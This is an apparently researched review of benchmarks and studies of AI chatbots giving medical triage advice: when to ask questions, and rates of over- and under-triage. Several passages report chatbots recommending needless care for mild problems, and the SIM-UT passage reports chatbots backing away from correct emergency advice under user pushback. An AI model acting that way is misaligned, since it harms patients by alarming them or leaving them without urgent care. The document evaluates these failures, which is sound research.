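*Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 135 CARE-BENCH stages, where each model chose directly among the four actions. Asking was the right action at 37 of the stages. The best model, GPT Sol, chose it at 10 of them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it at none. A chatbot can also ask too many questions.

The researchers then asked Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a list of options, a separate yes-or-no question about whether the information was sufficient to recommend care. Jev identified 36 of the 37 stages that needed more information, up from 3 when it chose among four actions. But it also classified the information as insufficient at 54 of the other 98 stages, so 60% of its requests for more information were needless. With a stricter cutoff, chosen on other cases, it identified 26 of the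 37 and made 15 needless requests.

At least one model can notice missing information when asked to look for it. But nearly every patient's story lacks something, so an advisor needs to know whether the missing fact matters, and checking for completeness doesn't establish that.

### HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known test that gives credit for asking questions. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that it contains 5,000 health conversations and that 262 physicians helped develop it. The survey also described models' early performance on emergencies and on seeking context as unreliable. *Linking Knowledge to Care* (2026) counts 594 conversations under context seeking, and You et al. count 482 under emergency referrals.

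Physicians wrote a separate list of criteria for each conversation and gave each criterion between −10 and 10 points. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), a language model marks which criteria an answer meets. The score is the sum of the points for those criteria, divided by the most points an answer could earn.

Suppose the list for the tired 40-year-old gives 8 points for asking about weight loss and fever, 5 for saying when to see a doctor and 4 for explaining common causes, and takes off 6 for promising that nothing is wrong. An answer that only asks scores 8 out of 17, or 47%, while one that does only the other two scores 53%. A long answer that does all three scores 100%. A company that trains its chatbot to score well on criteria like these will get answers like the one about dizziness, which CARE-BENCH counts as a fault.

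OpenAI's later benchmark, HealthBench Professional, corrects scores for answer length. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (November 2026) applies this correction to both the new benchmark and HealthBench Hard, a difficult subset of the original. The score of a 2,000-character answer doesn't change. Each additional 1,000 characters lowers the score by about 3 points out of 100 on Professional and 8 on Hard, and shorter answers gain points at the same rate.

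| Model | HealthBench Hard, adjusted for length | HealthBench Professional, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41.2 | 59.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32.0 | 57.8 |
| KMed-31B | 25.3 | 43.1 |

Before the correction, KMed-31B scored higher than both rivals on the Hard set, where its answers averaged about 4,100 characters and those of GPT-5.6-sol about 1,700. The correction discourages padding, but it wouldn't affect the dizziness answer, which is well under 2,000 characters. These are also overall scores, so they don't measure how often a model asks questions.

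*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) scored Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results, for accuracy and completeness. By theme, they earned 62% of the available points on emergency referrals but only 35% on context seeking. The low context-seeking score is unsurprising because the summaries can't hold a conversation, but it matters because many people with a symptom start with a search.

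HealthBench's physicians sorted conversations about possible emergencies into three groups: clear emergencies, clear non-emergencies, and cases that depend on a missing fact. You et al. found that GPT Sol recognised 76% of the last group, compared with 27% of the CARE-BENCH stages that called for a question. One likely reason is that a conversation about a possible emergency contains clues about what is missing, while a vague complaint doesn't. The models also only had to choose a label, not write the reply.

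When a fact is missing, HealthBench's physicians accept a reply that either asks for it or says what to do in each case. Unlike a question, advice for each case works even if the user never writes back, but it leaves users to decide which case is theirs. A good question works better when that decision is hard, for instance when the user doesn't know what a doctor would mean by "confusion".

In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026), physicians compared chatbot answers with answers written by other physicians. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, the free version, was less likely to fail to seek needed context than older models or the physicians who wrote answers. OpenAI doesn't give the rates. A doctor writing a single reply to a stranger may also ask less than one who sees the patient in person.

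Scores for handling missing information are probably too generous when only an AI does the grading. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 HealthBench conversations and tested whether four recent models noticed. AI graders approved between 66% and 84% of a sample of the answers, while one independent clinician approved 52% and another approved 70%. The cuts were crude, often in the middle of a word, and seven of the 33 different prompts in the sample weren't clinical decisions. But where the deletion removed something medically important, the gap between the AI graders and the clinicians was wider.

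### Putting a price on questions and tests

Other benchmarks let the model run an investigation and charge it for what it orders. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) does this with 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model starts with two or three sentences about the patient. It can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis, and a second model with the full case file reveals only what the first requests. Each $300 visit covers any number of questions until the next test. Test prices come from a large US health system.

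OpenAI's o3 model reached the right diagnosis in 78.6% of cases at an average cost of $7,850. Nori and colleagues at Microsoft then had the same model play a panel of five doctors. One tracked the most likely diagnoses, another looked for evidence against the leading one, and a third asked whether a cheaper test or a question would give the same information. As a panel, o3 was right in 79.9% of cases at an average cost of $2,397.

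One case shows where the savings come from. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. The model by itself suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered whether something in the hospital had poisoned the patient, and asked about hand sanitiser. The patient admitted drinking it, a blood test confirmed it, and the total cost was $795.

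This is the best illustration of a question as a cheap test, but the benchmark favours asking because extra questions within a visit are free. It also contains no healthy patients or harmless complaints, so it can't be used to estimate how many needless tests a few questions would save among people like the 40-year-old. *EvoClinician* (2026) describes a newer benchmark that charges for every turn of the conversation, which is more realistic for a user who is ill and typing on a phone.

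A longer investigation isn't always more wasteful. In *MedAction* (2026), training a model to investigate step by step raised its accuracy on 100 hard cases from 46% to 70%. The trained model used about four turns per case instead of three, and the average bill rose only from $841 to $1,011. OpenAI's o3-mini also used about four turns, but it was right in 62% of cases and its average bill was $1,162.

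More recent models are good at interviewing when interviewing is the task. *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 models on 333 cases written by clinicians. Each case has a simulated patient, a list of topics the model must ask about and a list of examinations or other steps it must complete. The model gets credit for a topic only by raising it, even if the patient volunteers the answer. The table shows four of the 31 models.

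| Model | Right diagnosis | Required topics raised | All required steps completed | Passed everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.7% | 89.9% | 44.1% | 29.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.7% | 84.4% | 49.8% | 28.8% |
| GPT-6-astra | 87.4% | 88.0% | 39.3% | 24.3% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 86.2% | 90.8% | 36.6% | 23.7% |

These models raise nearly nine in ten of the topics that clinicians consider essential, and most of the marks they lose are for examinations and other steps. But a typical case has four required topics, so a model with a 90% chance of raising each one, independently of the others, would miss at least one topic in about a third of cases.

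These results contrast sharply with those from CARE-BENCH, though the models and cases differ. In KlinikeBench the model has to conduct an interview and can have up to ten exchanges with the patient, whereas in CARE-BENCH it receives a worried message and has to decide whether an interview is needed. The low rate of asking in CARE-BENCH looks more like a tendency to answer immediately than an inability to think of questions. That would make the problem easier to fix, since a company can change its chatbot's default behaviour.

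### Google's clinic study

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) examined how real patients respond to an AI's questions, which simulated patients always answer. It tested Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) at a primary-care clinic in Boston between April and November 2025. Up to five days before an appointment they had already booked for a new problem, patients had a text conversation with AMIE, which took their history and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor.

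AMIE keeps a running list of likely diagnoses and missing facts, and uses it to choose its next question. Before suggesting anything, it summarises its understanding and invites corrections. A doctor watched every conversation live and could stop it if the patient was in danger or distress, if the advice might cause harm, or if the patient asked.

A hundred patients finished the conversation, and 98 also saw the doctor. The supervisors never stopped a conversation, but they stepped in with a comment three times, once to rule out a possible emergency, once to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct a date. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to up to six conversations.

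Eight weeks later, three doctors used the records to determine each patient's final diagnosis. AMIE's list had included it in 88 of the 98 cases, and its first suggestion was right in 55. Other doctors, who didn't know which plans came from AMIE, rated its management plans as no less safe or appropriate than those of the patients' own doctors, but less practical and less cost-effective. The comparison was uneven because the patients' own doctors had also examined them and could read AMIE's transcript.

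The study is good evidence that a chatbot can take a useful history from real people, but it provides little evidence about triage. Clinic staff had already removed anyone who needed emergency care, and the researchers excluded patients with known pregnancies or mental-health complaints. No patient went from the chat to an emergency department, so the study can't show whether AMIE would have stopped asking questions in time in an emergency. The study had no comparison group, and Google's parent company paid for it.

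A finer analysis of the conversations gives less support to the idea that more questions are better. When AMIE ended with the right diagnosis, its list of possible diagnoses was usually good from the first exchange and improved from there, but further questions didn't help when it ended with the wrong one. Its confidence rose in both cases, so an advisor that keeps asking until it is confident may end up overconfident in a wrong answer.

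### What questions cost

The most serious objection is that asking questions first can delay urgent help. Someone who reports crushing chest pain needs an ambulance immediately, and a question about family history would only postpone it.

Long interviews may also make people give up. Nearly everyone who started a conversation in the Boston study finished it, and the researchers don't mention anyone leaving because it took too long. But the patients received $25 or $50, used a computer instead of a phone, and knew that a doctor was watching. The supervisors noticed that older patients often needed much longer, partly because they typed slowly and had long lists of medicines. If 5% of ordinary users gave up at each question, 14% would be gone after three questions and 34% after eight. An advisor that asked eight questions before giving any advice would then give none to a third of the people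 who needed it.

A user's answers can also be wrong or vague. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), which varies how simulated patients express themselves while keeping the medical facts the same, models were much less accurate with patients who had little education or limited fluency. Extending a short interview barely improved accuracy, because the extra questions were mostly similar to the earlier ones. *AIPatient Arena* (2026) found that models often accept an unclear answer without following up.

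A question is less worth asking when the answers are unreliable. In the earlier example, asking the dizzy user about weakness was worthwhile if the chance of an emergency was between about 0.3% and 3.8%. If confused or hurried replies lower the question's sensitivity and specificity from 80% to 60%, the range shrinks to between 0.7% and 1.5%.

### When to stop asking

These objections count against long interviews and badly chosen questions more than against asking at all. An advisor can avoid most of the harm by asking only if some plausible answer would change the advice, and by giving urgent precautions first. In practice, it could work like this:

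1. If the message already describes an emergency, send the person to help and ask nothing first.
2. Otherwise, name the few danger signs that would call for an ambulance, so that someone who has one doesn't have to wait for the next question.
3. Decide what to recommend if the person never replies.
4. For each possible question, work out what the advice would be after each plausible answer. Drop the question if the advice stays the same.
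5. Ask the remaining questions in order of how much they could matter, two or three at a time.
6. Stop when no remaining question could change the advice, or when the chance that it would is too small to justify the user's time. Then give the advice and say what is still unknown.

If the 40-year-old doesn't reply, the model might advise waiting three weeks, with safety-netting. Drenching night sweats would change that advice to an appointment this week, and heavy periods would justify suggesting a blood count now, so both are worth asking about. "Is it worse in the afternoon?" probably isn't worth asking, because the answer wouldn't change the advice. The rule is stricter than the check that made Jev request so much needless information, since the model has to name an answer and the different advice it would lead to. It also doesn't depend on the model's confidence.

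In the fourth step, the advisor should consider some questions as a pair before dropping either, because two answers together can change the advice when neither would alone. Thirst and passing more urine than usual each have many harmless causes, but a tired person with both may have diabetes and needs medical help the same day.

Some users won't know the answer to an advisor's question. The advisor can then suggest a quick check. For example, a dizzy person who doesn't know whether one arm is weaker can raise both arms to see whether one drifts down. If the check doesn't settle it, more questions won't help, and the advice has to allow for both possibilities. A dizzy person who still can't tell whether one arm is weaker should go to hospital.

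## Do current chatbots reassure too much or alarm too much?

Even after asking good questions, a chatbot can give advice that is too calm or too urgent. In a test published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, ChatGPT Health recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies and care that was too urgent in 64.8% of cases that needed only care at home. The emergency figure got a lot of public attention, but the home-care figure matters more to most people who ask whether to worry. Both figures depend heavily on how the researchers built the test.

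### The ChatGPT Health test

For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York wrote 30 scenarios, ranging from a sore throat to a severe asthma attack. Each had two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one with added measurements such as blood tests, pulse and examination findings, for a total of 60 vignettes. They varied the patient's race and sex, whether the message included a remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious", and whether it mentioned an obstacle such as poor insurance. They tested each vignette with 16 combinations of these factors and collected 960 responses within four days of ChatGPT Health's launch.

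Every message ended with the same instructions, which required ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and pick one of four letters. The letters stood for monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department now. The chatbot had to pick a letter even if it would normally ask a question.

Three physicians used clinical guidelines to decide the right answers. They chose a single level for half of the vignettes and accepted either of two neighbouring levels for the rest. The table covers the vignettes with a single right answer.

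| Right advice | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| Doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| Doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

ChatGPT Health was most accurate on cases of intermediate urgency. It overestimated the urgency of some home-care cases but sent none of them to the emergency department. It also underestimated the urgency of some emergencies, but in each of those it still advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. One pair of vignettes, about a young adult with fatigue who feels the cold, resembles the case of the tired 40-year-old. The right advice was an appointment within weeks, and ChatGPT Health gave it in all 32 responses.

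### The emergencies behind the 51.6%

The 64 emergency responses come from just two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood from a lack of insulin). After a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested four textbook ones. The table shows how often ChatGPT Health under-triaged each.

| Emergency | With measurements | Symptoms and history only |
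|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 misses. The patient had been wheezing for 12 hours and had used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. In the version with measurements, the patient's blood carbon dioxide was also raised. ChatGPT Health's response identified this as an early sign of poor breathing, but gave more weight to the patient's ability to still speak in full sentences.

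If the textbook emergencies are included, the under-triage rate falls to 33 of 192, or 17%. Both percentages depend on which scenarios the researchers chose, so neither is a good estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses real emergencies. One of the paper's reviewers pointed out that the 16 variants of each vignette mostly produced the same advice, so they add little information. The study is closer to a test of six emergencies than of 192. ChatGPT Health nearly always under-triaged one of the six, sometimes under-triaged another, and never missed the other four.

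The two cases that ChatGPT Health missed are emergencies because of what may happen next, even though the patient can still talk and drink. Someone in that state may well ask a chatbot before calling an ambulance. Providing measurements didn't help. In the ketoacidosis case, all five misses came after ChatGPT Health had been given the blood test results, and it sometimes called the normal potassium and creatinine results reassuring. OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians, did better on the same vignettes. According to Weilnhammer and colleagues, it under-triaged 12.5% of the emergencies, and none when it had the measurements.

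In twelve other scenarios, including suspected appendicitis and a possible blood clot in the leg, the patient could reasonably either go to the emergency department or see a doctor within 48 hours. ChatGPT Health chose the less urgent option 73% of the time. The physicians accepted that choice, but someone who favors caution might object, because the chance of an emergency with suspected appendicitis is well above the 1% threshold from the dizzy user's example.

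OpenAI told Pulse, a magazine for British GPs, that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that the company updates the model continuously.

### Mild symptoms with and without measurements

The home-care cases bear most directly on whether to reassure someone or look for more evidence. ChatGPT Health recommended more urgent care than needed in 95.3% of them when it had only symptoms and history, and in 34.4% when it also had measurements. Readers can work out the count for each scenario from the totals in the paper's supplement.

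| Home-care scenario | Over-triaged with measurements | Over-triaged without |
|---|---|---|
| Sore throat with a mild fever | 0 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Blood in the urine after exercise | 3 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Harmless palpitations | 4 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Rectal bleeding in a young adult | 15 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| All four | 22 of 64 | 61 of 64 |

When the sore throat case included a negative strep test and a normal white blood cell count, ChatGPT Health recommended staying at home every time. Without those results, it usually advised seeing a doctor to check for strep. That advice counts as over-triage, but in practice it is a recommendation to gather evidence.

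Whether it was a mistake depends on the scenario. Both versions have the same right answer, so the physicians thought this patient, who could eat and drink normally, didn't need a test. Someone who favours testing only when the result could change the decision would probably agree. The same label is harder to defend for blood in the urine, because without a urine test neither the user nor the chatbot can tell whether exercise caused it.

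Most people who write to a chatbot have no laboratory results, so the 95.3% is more relevant to them than the 34.4%. Some could measure their own temperature or pulse, and a chatbot that asked for these first might avoid some needless appointments. The study can't show how many appointments, because it added all of a scenario's measurements at once. Measurements made little difference for rectal bleeding, so missing information doesn't explain all of the caution.

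### Friends' opinions and crisis banners

People often mention what someone else thinks of their symptoms. In the borderline cases, where the physicians accepted two levels, ChatGPT Health's advice shifted from its usual level in 13.3% of responses with such a remark and 3.3% without one.

The paper's abstract attributes this to friends or family playing the symptoms down. However, some of the remarks were false alarms, and only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care. Nearly all the shifted advice stayed within the range that the physicians accepted, and the remarks had no significant effect in clear cases. The study therefore shows that other people's opinions made borderline advice less stable, but it is weak evidence that "my friend says it's nothing" makes a chatbot falsely reassuring.

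The researchers also checked when ChatGPT Health displayed a banner with a link to the US suicide and crisis line. They tested 14 vignettes covering seven scenarios that involved suicidal thoughts. The banner appeared in 41 of 224 responses, and ten of the vignettes never triggered it. For a 27-year-old who had thought about an overdose, it appeared all 16 times when the message gave only symptoms, but never when the message also included normal blood test results, which have no bearing on the danger.

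In the 27-year-old's case, the written advice was always to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which the physicians had accepted, so a missing banner isn't the same as false reassurance. But the banner gives the person someone to contact immediately, and users can't predict when it will appear.

### The same vignettes in four formats

Patients don't normally ask a chatbot to answer with a letter. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this mattered. The researchers gave the 60 vignettes, without the 16 variations, to six models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also rewrote each vignette as a patient might put it, keeping all the facts, and a physician checked the rewrites.

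| Message | Answer | Correct on all 60 vignettes | Under-triage on the four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with an explanation | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's wording | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's wording | One letter only | 84.4% | 21% |

The format hardly affected overall accuracy, but it tripled the under-triage rate in emergencies. Much of this increase comes from how the answers were scored. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also sorted all the free-text answers into the four levels. They were told to score the main recommendation and ignore any conditions attached to it. Every answer they scored as a miss advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours or sooner.

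Many of these answers were more urgent than the score suggests. When the ketoacidosis message gave only symptoms, the models typically told the user to check their blood sugar and ketones (acids that build up without insulin) immediately, to see a doctor that day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check them. Someone who followed that advice would probably get help in time.

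The replication is strong evidence against treating 51.6% as the rate at which chatbots in general miss emergencies. It doesn't show that ChatGPT Health's answers were safe, because the researchers couldn't access the product in Australia. They also collected a new answer for each format instead of rescoring the same one, so the models may have changed their advice as well as its wording.

The asthma attack remains a problem. When the message gave only symptoms, the models recommended the emergency department in 4 of 12 answers to the original message, and in at most 2 of 12 in any other format. The physician who reviewed a sample of the answers thought same-day care was appropriate, but the three physicians in the original study had insisted on the emergency department. If experts disagree, a benchmark that accepts only one answer will count some reasonable advice as wrong.

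Free text can also make a model look better. In an asthma case that Fraile Navarro and colleagues wrote themselves, three of the models recommended emergency care every time in free text but in no more than 24% of answers when they had to choose a lettered option. The current version of the paper withdraws an earlier version's conclusion that natural conversation improves triage in general.

### Advice that depends on a check

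In 60% of all free-text answers, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the user had to check or report, such as going to the emergency department if a blood sugar reading is above 250. The models asked a direct question in 37% of answers and requested a measurement before deciding in 9%. These counts are approximate because they come from a keyword search.

Conditional advice recommends a test by telling the user what to find out and what to do after each result, which is what defenders of testing by thresholds want. But the user has to carry out the test correctly and act on the result, possibly while feeling ill.

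Suppose that half of the people who send the ketoacidosis message have the condition, and that a home check detects it in 95% of them and correctly rules it out in 90% of the others. If a chatbot sends 100 such people straight to hospital, 50 of the trips are needless. Telling them to check first prevents 45 of those trips but leaves two or three ill people at home. At the earlier limit of 99 needless trips per missed emergency, checking first does more harm than good. It does more good than harm if the chatbot also tells everyone to see a doctor the same day, and if the resulting delay for those two or three people is only about 10 times as bad as a needless trip.

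The user also has to be able to check the condition. A person with type 1 diabetes usually owns a blood sugar meter, but "Go to hospital if your oxygen level is low" is useless to somebody who can't measure it, unless the chatbot adds what to do without a reading.

### How instructions change the advice

A company can also change its chatbot's advice by changing the model's instructions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues added several paragraphs asking the models to reason like an experienced clinician and to separate how serious a condition might be from how soon someone must see the patient. The table compares the results with those from asking for a one-letter reply.

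| Model | One letter only | With the clinician's instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 86.7% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.8% | 88.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.5% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.7% | 66.7% |

Each model answered the 60 vignettes only once with the instruction, so a difference of three points is only two cases and may be chance. The 15-point fall for Gemini 3.1 Pro is less likely to be chance. Both Claude models did slightly better with the instruction when they didn't reason at length first, mainly because they over-triaged fewer of the cases without measurements. A company that tests an instruction on one model therefore can't assume it will work on another, or even on the same model with a different setting.

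The triage method can matter as much as the choice of model. Janiszewski and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on 50 cases using two earlier research methods. One under-triaged 10% of cases and over-triaged 20%, and the other under-triaged 18% and over-triaged 24%. Both let the model rely on its own medical knowledge, and their most common error was classifying urgent cases as emergencies. With ALLMTS, the system based on nurses' guidelines, the same model under-triaged 2% and over-triaged none, though the cases came from the organisation that wrote those guidelines. A short instruction can also shift the balance, as in CARE-BENCH, where it reduced missed care but increased unnecessary care.

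Another way to steer a model is to give it examples of correct answers. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested six small or inexpensive models with zero, four or twelve examples on 300 real messages that patients had sent to online doctors. Claude Haiku 4.5 with twelve examples did best, but it scored only 0.475 out of 1 on a measure that gives equal weight to each of four levels of care and counts both missed cases and false alarms. When two models agreed that a message needed only self-care, they were usually right, but their agreement on urgent cases was unreliable.

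Their data also weakly suggest that models lean towards caution. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the training messages on its own and chose self-care for 29% of them, while the two researchers chose it for 48% of the test messages they reviewed. Both sets came from the same pool, so the model was probably more cautious than the researchers, though the sets may have differed by chance.

### How chatbots compare with physicians

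Having doctors answer the same questions as a chatbot makes it easier to judge whether the chatbot is too cautious. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten physicians with five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. The cases included Reddit posts, messages from cancer patients and exam questions. For each case, the physicians and models decided whether the patient should manage at home, whether the patient should see someone in person, and whether the patient needed a test, a referral or another medical resource.

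On the original cases, GPT-4o matched the physicians' majority view 91.7% of the time, compared with 90.5% for individual physicians. However, most models recommended needless care more often than the physicians did. The comparison somewhat favours the physicians, because their votes helped determine the right answer. All five models are also well behind current ones.

The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the messages, adding emphasis in one version with words such as "really" and doubt in another with words such as "maybe". They also swapped or removed the patient's gender in cases where it shouldn't matter. In case a rewrite had changed the medical facts, they repeated the analysis using only cases in which the physicians' majority answer stayed the same. GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by 3.6 percentage points on average, Qwen 2.5's by 13.0 and DeepSeek-R1's by 14.2, while the physicians'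 accuracy rose by 0.8.

A change of tone could lead the models to recommend more care or less. One patient had stomach pain and blamed a spicy lunch. After the rewrite added a few words of doubt, all five models switched to recommending a test or other medical resource, which the physicians thought unnecessary. A cancer patient had found swallowing difficult and painful for a week. When the rewrite changed this to "some difficulty swallowing" and had the patient ask whether it was "likely" a side effect, four of the five models stopped recommending either a visit or a test, though the physicians wanted both.

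A chatbot may take mild wording as evidence of a mild illness, which is a problem for anyone who tends to understate their symptoms. A doctor who knows such a patient can allow for this habit. A chatbot could reduce the risk by asking for facts that don't depend on tone, such as whether the patient can swallow water.

### Psychiatric emergencies

In mental health, chatbots lean strongly towards caution. Weilnhammer and colleagues tested 15 of them on 112 psychiatric cases in March 2026. The chatbots made the most errors on cases that needed care within a week.

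| Right advice | Correct | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine care | 46% | 54% | – |
| Assessment within a week | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| Assessment within 24 to 48 hours | 52% | 48% | 0% |
| Immediate assessment | 94% | – | 6% |

The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, each time advising assessment within 24 to 48 hours. They often identified severe deterioration but didn't classify the case as an emergency because the person had no active suicidal intent or wasn't violent at the time. Similarly, in the asthma case, ChatGPT Health gave too much weight to the absence of one well-known danger sign.

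Missing information can't explain the over-triage here, because each message was about 560 words long and was meant to contain every fact needed to choose the right level. The forced choice doesn't explain it either, because 40% of the answers were still too urgent and 1.4% were not urgent enough when the researchers asked for a one-sentence recommendation without mentioning triage.

The chatbots mostly ranked the cases' urgency similarly, but differed in how readily they recommended urgent care. Those that missed fewer emergencies also tended to rate more cases as more urgent than they were. Applying a fixed correction to each chatbot's answers improved accuracy without increasing missed emergencies. The correction also worked on reworded versions of the same cases, though the researchers didn't test it on new ones. This suggests that developers could remove some of the excess caution without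 adding to the models' knowledge of psychiatry.

Clinicians were also less consistent in the middle of the scale. Two clinicians rating the same case chose the same level 63% of the time, so some of the chatbots' errors are in cases without an obvious right answer. Two authors work for Microsoft, which also paid for the clinicians' ratings.

### Models tested in summer 2026

The errors look different in more recent models. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 in July 2026 on 150 questions about breathing and the lungs, two thirds of them from real patients. The models answered in their own words, and two respiratory physicians graded the answers without knowing which model had written them.

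The physicians' scoring handled conditional advice more fairly than making a chatbot choose one lettered option does. They scored the recommendation that matched the symptoms in the question and ignored advice about symptoms the patient hadn't mentioned. They also accepted more than one level of care where that was reasonable.

| Error | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
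| Emergencies under-triaged, of 50 | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| All questions under-triaged, of 150 | 7 | 14 | 20 |
| All questions over-triaged, of 150 | 8 | 10 | 11 |

ChatGPT-5.5's errors were split about equally between advice that was too alarming and advice that was too calm, while Grok 4.1's were more often too calm. For the 100 questions that weren't emergencies, over-triage rates were between 8% and 11%, far below the 64.8% that Ramaswamy and colleagues found for home-care cases. Part of the difference probably comes from the accepted ranges and part from the questions, many of which were about matters such as managing a known lung disease, where there is little reason to recommend urgent care.

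Even the best of the three models rated 8% of emergencies as less urgent than they were. The emergencies it missed could vary from day to day, because the models sometimes gave different advice when asked the same question again. Each model answered the 150 questions twice, and its two answers differed enough to affect what a patient might do in 9 cases for ChatGPT-5.5, 16 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 23 for Grok 4.1. All three models are older than GPT-6-astra, so the newest chatbots may do better.

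Current chatbots have improved a great deal on the first ChatGPT. *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD* tested two early versions on the cases of 37 emergency-department patients in 2023. ChatGPT 3.5 gave unsafe advice in 41% of cases and was never too cautious. ChatGPT 4.0 gave unsafe advice in 22% and was too cautious in 3%. All the patients had already gone to an emergency department, so the models had few chances to be too cautious.

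### Longer conversations

Almost all of these tests used a single message, but users can argue with the answer. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes tests in which simulated users exchanged several messages with health chatbots built for services in South Africa, Kenya and India. The chatbots correctly recognised emergencies but backed away from their advice as the conversation continued. A test of only the first reply would have missed this. Users might have rated the later replies as more helpful, since few people want to be told to go to hospital. The developers fixed the problem before releasing the revised safety features.

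A longer conversation can also fail to correct a bad first impression. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) reports on models that rated a patient's urgency at five points during a conversation with a triage nurse. The ratings didn't become more accurate after the patient stated the main complaint, even though the rest of the conversation provided more evidence. If consumer chatbots behave the same way, they may continue to alarm users about frightening symptoms that have harmless explanations and reassure them about ordinary symptoms with worrying details.

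### The direction of error by type of case

Chatbots rarely underestimate the urgency of textbook emergencies such as a stroke. They are more likely to reassure too much when an illness is getting worse but the patient still seems fairly well, or when the patient plays it down. They tend to be too cautious with milder problems, especially in mental health and when they have no measurements. They usually err by one level of urgency in either direction, such as recommending a needless appointment for a sore throat or telling someone with a bad asthma attack to see a doctor tomorrow.

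Mild problems are much more common than emergencies, so most errors in everyday use are probably too cautious. Suppose 10,000 conversations about symptoms include 100 emergencies and 6,000 problems that need only care at home. At the rates from July 2026, a chatbot would under-triage 8 to 22 of the emergencies. If it over-triaged 10% of the mild problems, it would recommend 600 needless appointments. At 95%, the rate ChatGPT Health reached without measurements, it would recommend 5,700.

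Suppose that a missed emergency does 99 units of harm and a needless appointment does 0.2. Missing 8 emergencies then does 792 units of harm, while the needless appointments do 120 at the lower rate and 1,140 at the higher one. Under these assumptions, even the best of the July models does more harm by reassuring people if the lower rate is right, and more by alarming them if the higher one is. The true rate for ordinary messages about mild symptoms could be anywhere in between. A study that let current chatbots ask their questions and get answers before grading their advice would narrow the range.

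## Are a model's probabilities good enough to decide by?

Some advice is too calm or too urgent because the model has misjudged how likely a serious illness is. The earlier examples had low thresholds, 1% for sending the dizzy user to hospital and about 1.2% for recommending a blood test. With thresholds this low, an error of 2.5 percentage points, which would hardly matter in a weather forecast, can reverse the advice. If the dizzy user's true chance of an emergency is 0.5% and the model estimates 3%, the user makes a needless trip to hospital. If the true chance is 3% and the model estimates 0.5%, the user stays at home when they should be in hospital.

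The four views depend on exact probabilities to different degrees. Someone who would test only when the result could change the decision needs a fairly accurate number. Defenders of caution argue that if nobody can tell 0.5% from 3%, the advisor should send people for medical care. Supporters of waiting rely mostly on how rare serious disease is among similar people. Those who would ask questions first hope the answers will move the probability far enough that its exact value no longer matters.

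### Calibration and ranking

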